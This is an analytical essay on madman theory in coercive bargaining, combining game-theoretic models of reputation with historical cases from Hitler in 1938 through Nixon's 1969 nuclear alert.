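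Suppose two people must divide £100 and each demands £60. Each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will never accept less. Delay reduces the value of any settlement by about 10% a month. If both were known to be rational and had equal bargaining positions, they would immediately split the money roughly in half.

Suppose a rational bargainer can give in and take £40 now, or wait in the hope of £60. Waiting costs him about £4 a month, and he gains £20 if the other person gives in, so he breaks even by waiting if the other gives in at a rate of about 20% a month. In Abreu and Gul's solution, both rational bargainers give in at this rate. The first concession then comes after two and a half months on average, and anyone still holding out after about 23 months must be irrational.

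Neither of them gains from this. The rational bargainer can expect £40, the same as if he had given in on the first day and less than the £50 he could have had from an honest bargain. In general, if each demands a share α of the total, a rational bargainer can expect a share of 1 − α, and delay destroys more than 2α − 1 of the total. If both demanded £75, delay would destroy over half of the money.

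The outcome is very different if one of them has a stronger reputation. If the suspicion is 1% for Ann and 0.1% for Bob, and everything else stays the same, Abreu and Gul's formulas imply that Bob gives in at once with 90% probability and Ann can expect £58. Both suspicions are tiny, but the one about Ann is ten times as large. A leader who wants to gain from seeming stubborn should therefore worry less about how stubborn he seems than about whether his opponent seems just as stubborn.

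Patience also helps a bargainer, and a larger demand weakens him. If he asks for £90 out of £100, his opponent would get only £10 and so loses little by making him wait.

A bargainer does best when he is the only one who might be irrational, a case Abreu and Gul take from a 1991 textbook by Roger Myerson. If the two sides can make offers in quick succession, the person who might be stubborn gets his full demand almost immediately, however small his opponent's suspicion. The opponent gains nothing by waiting, because a rational person who is passing as stubborn will not reveal that he is rational by accepting less.

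This is the most encouraging of these results for someone who wants to seem immovable. But it requires the target to have no reputation for stubbornness of its own, which seems unlikely between two hostile states that have each spent years trying to look resolute. It also requires the stubborn type to be completely rigid. Abreu and Gul give an example in which the stubborn type demands a certain share but would secretly accept 80% of it. If the opponent offers that 80%, the stubborn type will take it, but a rational imitator may refuse because he can do better. The general result may then fail.

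As each bargainer's suspicion that the other is stubborn shrinks towards zero, so does the delay, provided that a stubborn person might insist on any of a wide range of demands. Imitating a stubborn person still affects how the two divide the money, but they settle quickly and lose little of its value. The more patient bargainer gets more. If one discounts the future twice as fast as the other, he gets about a third.

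### A single crisis

In *War with Crazy Types*, Acharya and Grillo (2015) applied this kind of reasoning to madman theory. Their "crazy" leader always takes the more aggressive of two options, whether or not it is in his interest. In bargaining, he makes or accepts only offers that give him an unreasonably large share.

The argument begins with a crisis in which country A can attack country B or leave it in peace. If A attacks, B can surrender or retaliate. If B retaliates, a sane A agrees to an armistice, while a crazy A chooses total war. In one version of the example, surrender is worth 1 to B, an armistice 1.1 and total war 0, so B does better to surrender if the chance that A is crazy is above about 9%. B initially puts that chance at 1%.

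Suppose there are 1,000 such countries in A's position, 10 of them crazy. If all the sane ones attacked, B would still see only a 1% chance that A was crazy and would retaliate, which a sane A would regret. Leaders who only talked failed for the same reason. If none of the sane ones attacked, B would know that any attacker was crazy and would surrender, so a sane A would gain by attacking. The solution is for about 100 of the 990 sane countries to attack. B then faces 110 attackers, 10 of them crazy, which is exactly the proportion at which it is willing either to surrender or to retaliate. It retaliates about 91% of the time.

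War results in about 100 of the 1,000 cases, although only 10 of the countries are crazy, so both sides are sane in roughly nine out of ten wars. The danger is greatest when B is weak. B then gains so little from an armistice that even a modest chance of facing a crazy A would make it surrender, which tempts more sane countries to attack. If an armistice were worth 2 to B instead of 1.1, the chance of war would fall from 10% to about 1%.

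A sane country that attacks does no better on average than if it had kept the peace. Its opponent sometimes surrenders, but the attacker ends up fighting often enough to cancel out the gain, just as the leaders who gave up 1 to make their claim gained 1 from it. B is worse off than if nobody had any reason to pretend.

Acharya and Grillo then let either country be crazy and allow B to offer a settlement after an attack. When each side is almost sure that the other is sane, both sometimes pretend to be crazy, and A still gains nothing on average. A would do better if it could promise to pretend less often, but B would have no reason to believe the promise. B also has a motive to hold out, because sane countries would attack it more often if it conceded too readily.

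Pretending to be crazy does help a sane A when A already has a strong enough reputation for craziness and B is probably sane. A then always attacks, and gets more on average than it would have had in peace. In the simple crisis, this happens when B's initial estimate of the chance that A is crazy is above B's critical risk of about 9%, so the advantage comes mostly from what B believed before the crisis began. When B seems likely enough to be crazy, a sane A does not attack.

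These findings look less favourable to madman theory than those of Kreps and Wilson, whose ordinary owner makes good profits by imitating a violent one. Much of the difference comes from the number of encounters, because the owner profits from his reputation in towns where he does not have to fight. When too few towns are left for his reputation to deter the next rival, he too can expect to gain nothing by imitating a violent owner.

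Acharya and Grillo's full model depends on the assumption that B would rather satisfy a crazy attacker than fight him, even though the attacker wants more than he would have had in peace. If he wanted so much that B preferred to fight, B would never offer it, and a sane A would gain nothing by imitating him. McManus thinks the model supports madman theory but warns that it defines craziness narrowly and that its conclusions may not apply to crises with a different structure.

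### Toughness that is not an act

In these models, a sane player gains, if at all, by being mistaken for a different type of player. Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, asked instead what would happen if people actually developed unusual attitudes to conflict. In their model, people may want something other than what brings them resources, but those who obtain more resources reproduce more, so the attitudes that help people gain resources spread.

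Little and Zeitzoff found that being "irrationally" tough wins people better bargains but also draws them into more wasteful conflicts. As McManus describes it, an irrationally tough person rejects a low offer even when fighting will leave him with less. Little and Zeitzoff conclude that evolution produces such biases and that they inevitably lead to some conflict.

This supports Schelling's view that rationality can be a handicap, but it offers little help to a leader who is only pretending. The tough person in this model really will fight over a bad offer, yet even he can expect better offers only if others can recognise that he is tough. If they can't, they will make him the same offer as everyone else, and he will reject it and fight.

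## The case that it depends on what kind of madness is believed

A leader who convinces his opponent that he is mad may end up worse off. The opponent gives in to avoid war, but a leader who would start a ruinous war over a refusal might also start one after a concession.

Ellsberg's arithmetic leaves this danger out, because it assumes that a target who complies is safe. Let p again be the chance of the harm if the target resists, and let q be the chance of the harm if it complies. Complying now costs L + q × W on average instead of L, so the target does better to comply when

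p − q > L/W.

Suppose that the target would lose 1 unit by complying and 100 in a war, and sees a 5% chance of war if it resists. It should concede if it expects that to bring safety, but not if it would still see a 4.5% chance of war afterward, because conceding would then lower the danger by only half a percentage point. A leader who behaves more alarmingly gains nothing if doing so raises both chances of war by the same amount.

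### The promise to stop

The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes the assurance that goes with a threat from ordinary reassurance between states, because the threatener doesn't claim to be harmless. The resulting difficulty, which *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the "assurance dilemma", is that whatever a state does to strengthen its threat tends to weaken its promise.

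*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus 2017) models when states need threats and when they need assurances. Threats are useful in most disputes, because both sides usually prefer a range of settlements to war, and a threat helps a state get a better one within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would otherwise break out, either because the two sides value compromise too little or because power is shifting between them.

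A concession can shift the balance of power. In the model, as McManus later summarised it, a state can still attack after the other side has met its demand. A state that would lose little in a war may therefore find it harder to win concessions peacefully, because its target fears a later attack and hesitates to give up anything that would weaken its defences.

Suppose a country gives up the hills that guard its capital to an enemy leader who threatens war. He now has an even chance of taking the rest of the country, which he values at 10, so another attack would gain him 5 on average, before counting his losses. He will stop at the hills if he counts the losses from a war as 8, but he will keep going if he cares so little about casualties that he counts them as only 1. His indifference to casualties made his threat believable, but it also means the country can't trust his promise to stop.

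Sane governments have a version of this problem too. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats easier to believe but its promises harder to believe, because a strong state can always make further demands. In their view, such a state needs a reputation for restraint.

They tested this in March 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam for five years, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Those who read that China had kept the deal found its assurances more believable. Respondents were also more willing to accept China's demand when its threats and its assurances were both credible. The result suggests that people think about what will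 happen after they give in, although a government in a crisis may not respond as members of the public do in a survey.

### Three objections

Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, conclude that madman behaviour rarely, if ever, succeeds. They argue that opponents often miss the message, often disbelieve it when they receive it, and may not expect giving in to make them safe even when they believe it.

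Their examples of missed messages include Khrushchev's over Berlin. At the start of the crisis in 1958, he moved medium-range missiles to bases near the city, but American intelligence largely failed to notice. In 1961 he ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever made, but it took place only in late October, after he had dropped the issue and settled for walling off West Berlin.

These signals failed, but a sane leader's missiles would have been just as hard to spot. A madman's special difficulty is making a clear threat while behaving confusingly. Western governments did notice Khrushchev's temper, the part of the message that concerned his sanity. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything".

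Seitz and Talmadge give several reasons why opponents might disbelieve the message. One is that leaders acquire their reputations early, so a politician known to be shrewd cannot suddenly convince opponents that he is mad. This restricts who can use the strategy, but it doesn't hinder a leader who already seemed strange before he took office.

Another reason is that starting a nuclear war against an enemy who can retaliate would be suicidal. A leader who relies on Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance can point to dangers outside himself, such as a rogue commander, but the madman has to persuade his opponent that he would start the war deliberately. Seitz and Talmadge think this was impossible for Khrushchev, especially while the United States had the stronger nuclear arsenal. But seeming mad was supposed to solve this problem, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't show that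 seeming mad fails. Whether it failed for Khrushchev depends on how likely his opponents thought war was, and their records are more mixed than Seitz and Talmadge suggest.

Allies can also undermine a leader's attempt to seem mad. If he consults them, they may dilute or expose the plan, and if he doesn't, they may try to restrain him once they find out. After China intervened in the Korean War in 1950, President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons. Four days later the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arrived in Washington, and Truman eventually promised to consult Britain before any nuclear strike. Truman was not pretending to be mad, but an ally would presumably be even keener to restrain a president who was. Such interference would be less of a problem for a dictator with no important allies.

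The objection about assurance is the most serious, because it applies even to a leader whom everyone understands and believes. Seitz and Talmadge point out that a leader who makes extreme demands about everything becomes highly predictable. The target expects any concession to bring further demands, which it would have to resist from a weaker position. It may therefore refuse now, or attack him before he grows stronger.

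This objection does not fit easily with the claim that nobody believes madmen. An opponent who is sure that a leader is bluffing has no reason to wonder whether a concession would satisfy that leader. Seitz and Talmadge's list of failures omits Hitler in 1938, who got what he demanded. Their point about assurance concerns leaders who seem mad about everything, a qualification they take from McManus.

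### Four kinds of perceived madness

McManus first distinguishes between extreme preferences and deviation from consequence-based decision-making, building on Ellsberg's two ways of being convincingly mad. She then distinguishes types of madness by how widely they seem to apply. Situational madness appears only over a particular issue or after a particular trigger, while dispositional madness is part of the leader's character and appears everywhere.

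The man who pays lawyers to keep his strip of garden has situational extreme preferences if he is easy-going about everything else, and dispositional ones if he sues over every hedge, parking space and barking dog in the street. A motorist deviates situationally if he fights only people who honk at him, and dispositionally if he gets out and hits people at random.

The table gives McManus's prediction for each kind of madness, with invented figures to show the reasoning. If complying would harm the target a tenth as much as war, the target should comply when doing so lowers the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points.

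| What the target believes | McManus's prediction for the leader | Chance of war if the target resists | Chance of war if it complies | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational extreme preferences | Helpful | 95% | 2% | 93 |
| Situational deviation | Potentially helpful | 15% | 2% | 13 |
| Dispositional extreme preferences | Harmful | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| Dispositional deviation | Harmful | 15% | 12% | 3 |

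A leader with situational extreme preferences will almost certainly fight if the target refuses his demand, but has no reason to fight once he gets what he is obsessed with. The target can concede without much fear of setting a precedent, so it probably will unless it cares enough about the issue to fight.

Situational deviation gives the target a similar reason to avoid provoking the leader, but the danger is less certain because it depends on his mood. McManus therefore expects it to work on some opponents but not on more determined ones. In the table, a target that would lose a fifth as much by complying as by fighting should refuse this leader's demands but give in to a leader with situational extreme preferences.

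Dispositional extreme preferences make a leader's threats just as believable, but the target expects him to move on to another dispute once he wins this one. The target must therefore keep conceding or eventually fight, and it may prefer to fight before he becomes stronger. McManus acknowledges that a target might still comply to gain time.

With dispositional deviation, a mood swing or delusion may lead the leader to attack no matter what the target does. The target therefore gains little safety by complying and has a reason to remove the leader.

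These predictions cast doubt on Ellsberg's view that indifference to the losses of war is one of the most useful attitudes for a blackmailer. A leader who doesn't mind mass death in a quarrel over one city presumably wouldn't mind it in a quarrel over another. An obsession with one piece of territory is easier to present as limited.

### What opponents believed about four leaders

McManus compares these predictions with four crises, using diplomatic records, intelligence reports and memoirs to find out how each leader's opponents saw him.

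In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. British officials often called him mad. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, complained in early September that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on a man who was "half mad". Yet after meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". The ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, thought Hitler's sense of values so abnormal that "argument seems powerless". Chamberlain was certain that refusing the demand would mean war.

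Hitler also provided the assurance, telling Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he did not want people of other races in the Reich. Chamberlain told his closest colleagues that he believed this, and Britain and France gave way at the end of September.

Chamberlain quite likely exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win his colleagues' approval. McManus replies that Chamberlain would have needed to exaggerate only if his colleagues cared whether Hitler's ambitions were limited. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that Britain would have fought if it had thought his ambitions unlimited, since the British also greatly feared the German armed forces.

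Khrushchev is McManus's example of situational deviation. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months before he would sign a treaty with East Germany ending their military access to West Berlin. Few Western officials thought he valued the city more than survival. The British ambassador in Moscow, Patrick Reilly, described him as "a normal human being, with a normal family life", and noted that he had lost a son in the Second World War. Western officials worried instead about his temper. In 1956 John Foster Dulles had told the US National Security Council that Khrushchev was often drunk and capable of acting without calculating the consequences.

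After a British delegation visited Khrushchev in 1959, Reilly warned that it would be hard to stand firm on Berlin without provoking a "wild emotional reaction". The British government wanted to recognise East Germany and negotiate new access rights. President Eisenhower regretted that the United States had committed itself so strongly to West Berlin, but thought backing down would gravely damage its reputation. Khrushchev disavowed his ultimatum in September 1959.

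Seitz and Talmadge say that Western leaders dismissed Khrushchev's threats, while McManus says they took the risk seriously and decided to accept it. There is evidence for both. A State Department report of March 1959 called his mood swings strategic, and Nixon, then vice-president, came back from Moscow that July convinced that Khrushchev was acting. But senior officials, including Eisenhower, discussed military contingency plans throughout the crisis. McManus's reading better explains why Britain was ready to make concessions. Even so, the evidence that this kind of madness can help is limited to a concession that Britain was willing to make but Khrushchev never received.

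Saddam Hussein is the example of dispositional extreme preferences. A British intelligence profile of November 2002 called him "a judicious political calculator" who was "by no means irrational". It also described him as a risk-taker who was driven to expand his power and wanted to be remembered alongside Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin. President George W. Bush called him a madman and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box". On McManus's account, this view made it seem more likely that he had the alleged weapons and impossible to deter him from using them. It also made a later war seem probable even if he had no such weapons. He readmitted weapons inspectors in late 2002, but this concession did not prevent the invasion.

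Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that American threats failed partly because Washington would not promise to leave Saddam in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons. Saddam may therefore have seen little safety in complying, just as the Bush administration saw little safety in leaving him alone.

The Libyan leader Muammar al-Qaddafi is the example of dispositional deviation. President Reagan called him the "mad dog of the Middle East". His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, repeated intelligence rumours that an incurable venereal disease gave Qaddafi bouts of madness. The CIA judged him "not controllable". In 1986, after the La Belle disco bombing, American aircraft struck Libya, and their targets included the barracks where he lived. The White House had prepared a statement calling his death, if it happened, "a fortunate by-product" of self-defence.

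This case fits less well. Reagan said publicly that the attack would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons" to change his behaviour, which would be pointless if he could not weigh consequences. McManus doubts that this was a serious motive for the attack, but accepts that American officials also saw Qaddafi as pursuing real goals. Later events suggest he could respond to incentives. In 2003, according to Cebul and colleagues, he repeatedly sought and obtained American assurances against regime change before dismantling his nuclear programme.

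### How much four cases can show

McManus calls her study a plausibility probe, an early check on whether a theory fits real events well enough to deserve further testing. She picked the cases from a small number of leaders with clear reputations for madness and enough surviving records. She acknowledges that other causes affected every outcome.

Military strength is the most troublesome of these. Hitler and Khrushchev, whose perceived madness was situational, could inflict terrible losses on their opponents. Saddam and Qaddafi, whose perceived madness was dispositional, were far weaker than the United States. Because the four cases divide the same way by military strength as by type of madness, they cannot be used to tell which factor explains the results. McManus answers that the fear of Saddam becoming stronger was a reason to attack him, and that Washington would probably have tolerated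 more from both Saddam and Qaddafi if it had not seen each provocation as part of a pattern.

The four leaders also wanted different things from their opponents. Hitler and Khrushchev made demands, whereas Saddam and Qaddafi acted first and then tried to deter a response. McManus points out that acting first should have helped them, since it meant the United States would have to start the fighting.

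Hitler's next move offers a rough way to separate the effect of his strength from that of the type of madness others saw in him. In March 1939 he occupied the rest of the Czech lands, whose people were mostly not German, so it was no longer plausible that he wanted only to unite Germans. He was now stronger than in 1938, yet Britain promised within weeks to support Poland and went to war when he invaded it. McManus's theory would predict this response to a leader whose madness had come to look dispositional, though progress in British rearmament may also have contributed.

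### Choosing a type and recognising it in time

McManus leaves open how far leaders can control their reputations. Hitler clearly tried to, and for some months he succeeded. Khrushchev seemed volatile, but the Americans increasingly saw this as an act once they got to know him. Saddam's reputation depended heavily on who was judging him. The Clinton administration thought he cared most about staying in power and that it could contain him, while its successor thought he would never stop.

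A leader who wants to seem mad about only one thing has to behave sensibly about everything else. Fortune (2026) similarly argues that the pose works only if it is exceptional. Such restraint is possible, and a record of keeping agreements would help. But merely saying that his ambitions are limited does little to make a leader credible, since one with unlimited ambitions would say the same. According to Cebul and colleagues, a public assurance is credible in Kydd and McManus's model because a leader who breaks it suffers politically at home. A dictator may have little reason to fear such a penalty.

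A leader's type is also hard to be sure of before the crisis is over. McManus reduces the risk of hindsight by relying on what officials said at the time, often in private, though much of her evidence on Saddam and Qaddafi comes from memoirs by people justifying the use of force. Even remarks made at the time do not always point to one type. Henderson also wrote in September 1938 that megalomania was driving Hitler and might have taken him across "the border-line of insanity". Someone who read only that could reasonably have classed Hitler as dispositionally mad and predicted that Britain would resist.

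In comparing Clinton and Bush, McManus says Clinton saw Saddam's extreme preferences as more situational because his administration thought Saddam could be deterred. But that is a belief about how extreme Saddam was, and it doesn't mean his ambitions were confined to one issue. If analysts can classify any leader who seems manageable as situational, the theory becomes much harder to prove wrong. A fairer test would have people classify leaders from documents written before each outcome, without knowing how the crisis ended.

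McManus sets aside the possibility that opponents are unsure which type they face, but this uncertainty may matter a great deal. With the table's figures for the two kinds of extreme preferences, the target should comply unless it is more than about 94% sure that the leader's ambitions are unlimited. If conceding would weaken the target enough to make a later war 50% more costly, that threshold falls to about 62%. A serious hope that Hitler would stop at the Sudetenland might therefore have been enough for Chamberlain to concede it, even if he was not confident.

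## Whether Nixon was believed in 1969

The madman remark comes from the memory of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, who published it in 1978. Records from Nixon's presidency do not confirm the wording, but they show that his White House was using the same idea. In March 1969 a strategy paper, probably drafted by the aide Morton Halperin, recommended making the Soviet Union worry that the Americans were losing patience and "may get out of control". In 1972 the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told a Defense Department official that the president's strategy in Vietnam and the Middle East was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'". The National Security Archive (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, has published both documents.

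Kissinger later denied that any madman theory had been in operation. In *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, the historian Jeremi Suri describes asking him about it over lunch more than 35 years afterwards. Suri had just asked what would have happened if a nuclear-armed bomber had crashed. That gave Kissinger a reason to play the matter down, so his private remarks from 1972 are better evidence.

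In Haldeman's account, the claim that nobody could restrain Nixon was to come from his aides. A worried aide is more believable than the president on this point, because the aide seems to be admitting something embarrassing, while a president who announces that he is mad sounds rather sane. Using aides also gives the opponent somebody reasonable to negotiate with. But aides could say this whether or not it was true, and if they really can't restrain the president, they can't promise that he will stop once he gets what he wants.

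Ellsberg doubted that Nixon had drawn on his lectures, and Nixon had another reason to believe in such threats. He had been vice-president to Dwight Eisenhower, who claimed to have ended the Korean War in 1953 by sending China a nuclear warning through the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. When Eisenhower repeated the story to President Johnson in 1965, State Department officials searched the files and found no record of such an explicit threat. Dulles's notes say only that he told Nehru the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser, military exertion" if the talks failed. The National Security Archive considers other reasons far more important to Mao Zedong's decision to stop fighting. Nixon may therefore have based his confidence in such threats on a mistaken account of how the war ended.

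### A deadline for Hanoi

Nixon wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its troops from the South while the United States withdrew its own, and he thought the Soviet Union could make it agree. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) reports that in February 1969 he told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviets supplied 85% of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there. He therefore directed his threats that year at both Hanoi and Moscow.

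The planning began on 27 January, a week after Nixon took office, when he and Kissinger had lunch at the Pentagon with the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Earle Wheeler. They discussed military moves that might "jar" the North Vietnamese into concessions. Wheeler's staff then suggested several, real or feigned, including a "technical escalation" in which experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would visit the Far East while American officials dropped hints. Laird passed the list on but commented that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than its prospects. Kissinger asked for something less conspicuous and less risky.

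Nixon then approved a feint. In the spring of 1969 carrier aircraft began practising mine-laying in Subic Bay in the Philippines, to make Hanoi suspect that the Americans were about to close its ports. The feint did not intimidate Hanoi, but it alarmed two investigators for a US Senate subcommittee, who learned in August that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines to Subic Bay. The officers they questioned said the activity was routine, but the investigators did not believe them.

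Kissinger was meanwhile weakening the impression that Nixon was obsessed with communism. In May he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided that a "fairly reasonable interval" passed between an agreement and the new system. This assurance was useful because it suggested that American demands had a limit. But Kissinger was also telling the Soviets that Nixon could live with a communist victory if it came late enough. A president with extreme preferences about communism could not have taken that position, and it gave an opponent good reason to wait.

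On 15 July Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to give Hanoi a spoken warning. If the Paris talks had produced no solution by 1 November, the first anniversary of President Johnson's bombing halt in the North, Nixon would "regretfully" have to take "measures of great consequence and force". Early in August he told the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had his own contacts in Hanoi, that he did not make idle threats. On 27 September Nixon telephoned Kissinger, as the two had arranged, during Kissinger's meeting with Dobrynin, and Kissinger passed on the message that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

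The warning given to Sainteny was a conventional ultimatum from a reluctant but deliberate man, which a sane president could have sent without pretending anything. Only the warning about the train suggested that events were escaping control, and it did not explain what was driving the train or why Nixon could not stop it. It resembled Khrushchev's warning that rockets would fly "automatically".

### Why Nixon dropped the attack

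The ultimatum had a real plan behind it. In July the Navy drew up a 50-page scheme, code-named Duck Hook, to mine the port of Haiphong using one, two or three aircraft carriers. Kissinger and his aides then decided that mining would not be enough, and the plan grew to include bombing cities and industry. A mid-September paper listed two nuclear options: closing three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos with a "clean" weapon, probably meaning one that produced little fallout, and cutting two railways to China. Anthony Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, asked what the United States would do after setting such a precedent, and what it would do if the attacks failed.

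Nixon called off the operation in October. One of his worries was the antiwar movement, which had scheduled nationwide demonstrations for 15 October and more for mid-November, on either side of his deadline. On 29 September, he told Kissinger by telephone that an attack in early November might feed "a massive adverse reaction" among the demonstrators, and asked whether he could strike before 15 October instead. Kissinger said he could, but that it would confuse the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them". A threat with a deadline implies a promise to wait until then, and Kissinger did not want to break it.

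Laird raised military objections to a related plan by the Joint Chiefs, code-named Pruning Knife, but much of what he wrote applied equally to Duck Hook. The CIA expected a blockade to cause only temporary disruption, since Hanoi had reserves and could import supplies overland. The United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days, and a Soviet ship might be sunk. Laird also expected a "devastating" public reaction if American casualties grew.

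The Wilson Center's *Nixon's Nuclear Specter*, a summary of the 2015 book of that name by William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball, adds that Hanoi's defiance of the earlier threats influenced Nixon's decision to stop. *The Movement and the "Madman"*, a television documentary that draws on the book, mainly credits the protesters. The documents show that their plans weighed on Nixon, but he had several good reasons to stop, and it is hard to see how to rank them.

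All of these reasons would sway a man who weighs consequences. Hanoi could follow the American protests in the newspapers and guess, without knowing Nixon's thoughts, that he cared about votes. The public could apparently restrain him even if his aides could not.

### A secret alert

With the attack cancelled and the deadline approaching, Nixon ordered a secret worldwide alert, which the Pentagon called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. Kissinger wanted military actions that would convince the Soviet Union that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November". In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs ordered the Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers, to take actions that the Soviets could detect but would not find threatening.

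| October 1969 | What American forces did |
|---|---|
| 13th | Strategic Air Command stopped its training flights and moved more bombers to ground alert |
| 17th | The White House approved further measures around the world |
| 18th | The bombers resumed flying |
| 20th | The destroyer *Orleck* shadowed the *Svirsk*, a Soviet merchant ship heading for Haiphong |
| 25th | Strategic Air Command stopped its flights again |
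| 27th–30th | B-52 bombers flew with nuclear weapons on board in Operation Giant Lance |
| 30th | The Joint Chiefs ended the test |

Aircraft carriers, destroyers and cruisers manoeuvred in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan, and the Navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. A small drone from the *Orleck* filmed the Soviet sailors watching it. The land-based nuclear missiles took no part because they were always on high alert and their crews had no visible way to signal it. Wheeler left the official alert level unchanged. His *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969) proposed phasing the extra measures so that the signals to the Soviets would intensify up to 30 October.

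According to Suri, 18 B-52s took off from the western United States on 27 October as part of Giant Lance and flew for 18 hours towards the eastern border of the Soviet Union. The order that Burr and Kimball published had the bombers circling over eastern Alaska, close enough to be noticed but too far away to look like an attack, so Suri's description of them hurtling towards their targets is probably exaggerated.

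Very few people knew the purpose of the test. The commanders who carried it out in Europe, the Pacific and elsewhere received no explanation, though some officers in Strategic Air Command guessed that it concerned Vietnam. The commanders' press officers could say only that they did not comment on readiness tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) quotes a letter that Wheeler sent to Laird on 6 November, a week after the test ended, saying that the operation's success was difficult to measure because its objectives were "unknown".

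Kissinger had modest hopes. The State Department historians who edited Wheeler's memorandum quote two telephone calls he made on 20 October, apparently about the alert. At 11:10 a.m. he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that there was now a 30% chance of success. At 12:30 p.m. he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that the chance was 10%, and that "it has no business succeeding, but it may."

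### What Moscow noticed

American intelligence agencies watched for a Soviet response throughout. The Soviet navy noticed the American vessels in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping them there to hold its attention. On 21 October two Soviet missile ships on their way to Egypt turned round in the Red Sea and joined others near Somalia. But an assassin had killed the Somali president on 15 October, and a coup followed on the 21st. The CIA concluded in *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), dated 27 October, that the Soviet ships were reacting partly to the American vessels nearby, in the context of that local crisis, and not to a worldwide alert.

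The CIA thought that only one of the Soviet and Chinese movements it examined seemed clearly related to the test. Censors have blacked out what it was, and the CIA was not sure even of that one, because the Soviets might have been watching two military exercises that the Americans were also running. The agency saw no general alert in the Soviet Union and no mention of the American measures in the Soviet press or in diplomacy. A day later, *Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (1969), from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), listed normal activity among the Soviet rocket troops, air defences and ground forces. A Soviet frigate was shadowing two American destroyers in the Sea of Japan, and other ships were keeping watch in the Mediterranean.

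These reports cover only what Americans could observe from outside. Officials in Moscow may have been more worried than their forces' behaviour suggested, but the National Security Archive has found no sign of this. The memoirs of Dobrynin and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, do not show that either man knew of the alert. On 17 October Kissinger told Haldeman that Dobrynin's request to see Nixon might be the "big break" on Vietnam, but neither Soviet policy on Vietnam nor Hanoi's position in Paris changed. Nixon's deadline passed without an attack, and on 3 November he gave a speech on the war.

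### Was the alert about Vietnam?

The State Department's historians, who had full access to the classified records, reported that they could find no definitive explanation for the alert, but they offered two possible ones. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to fear a nuclear attack on North Vietnam and press Hanoi to negotiate. Or he may have wanted to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China during their violent border dispute. If the alert was not about Vietnam, it is weak evidence about whether his threats there were believable.

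The second explanation has some support. American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. In his memoirs, Kissinger does not mention the alert by name, but he writes that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against those facilities.

The evidence that the alert was about Vietnam comes from closer to the event. Haldeman wrote in his diary on 17 October, while the test was under way, that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" going on to try to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. The planning papers refer to 1 November, which was the deadline for Hanoi and had no special meaning for China. Nixon's staff kept reports on the alert in their Vietnam files, and the destroyers were following ships bound for Haiphong. When Suri asked Kissinger about the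 operation decades later, he said it was meant to back up American threats and push the Soviets for help in Vietnam. The timing also fits the China explanation poorly, because the Americans sent up armed bombers a week after Soviet and Chinese negotiators opened border talks on 20 October.

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, and Burr and Kimball all think the alert was about Vietnam, and they are probably right. Nixon could have had China in mind as well. But even if his main purpose was to deter an attack on China, the absence of an attack does not show that the alert worked. There is no evidence that Soviet leaders connected the American measures with China or changed their plans because of them. China also went on alert during the same weeks. The CIA could not determine why, but it considered the possibility that China was reacting to the American alert.

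### Unseen, disbelieved or outweighed

Nixon's threats could have failed because his opponents missed them, did not believe them, or believed them and still preferred to resist. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* adds that the Soviets may not have had the influence over Hanoi that Nixon supposed. The reason for failure probably differs between the summer warnings and the October alert.

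The Soviets seem to have detected parts of the alert without understanding what they were meant to convey, which is unsurprising, since the officers carrying it out did not understand it either. Soviet analysts could explain a destroyer in the Gulf of Aden by a coup and a naval exercise. The Americans had also asked for actions that were noticeable but not threatening, and such actions are easy to dismiss as routine. Sane governments often move ships and stop training flights, so even an attentive Soviet officer would have had no reason to think it more likely that Nixon was unbalanced.

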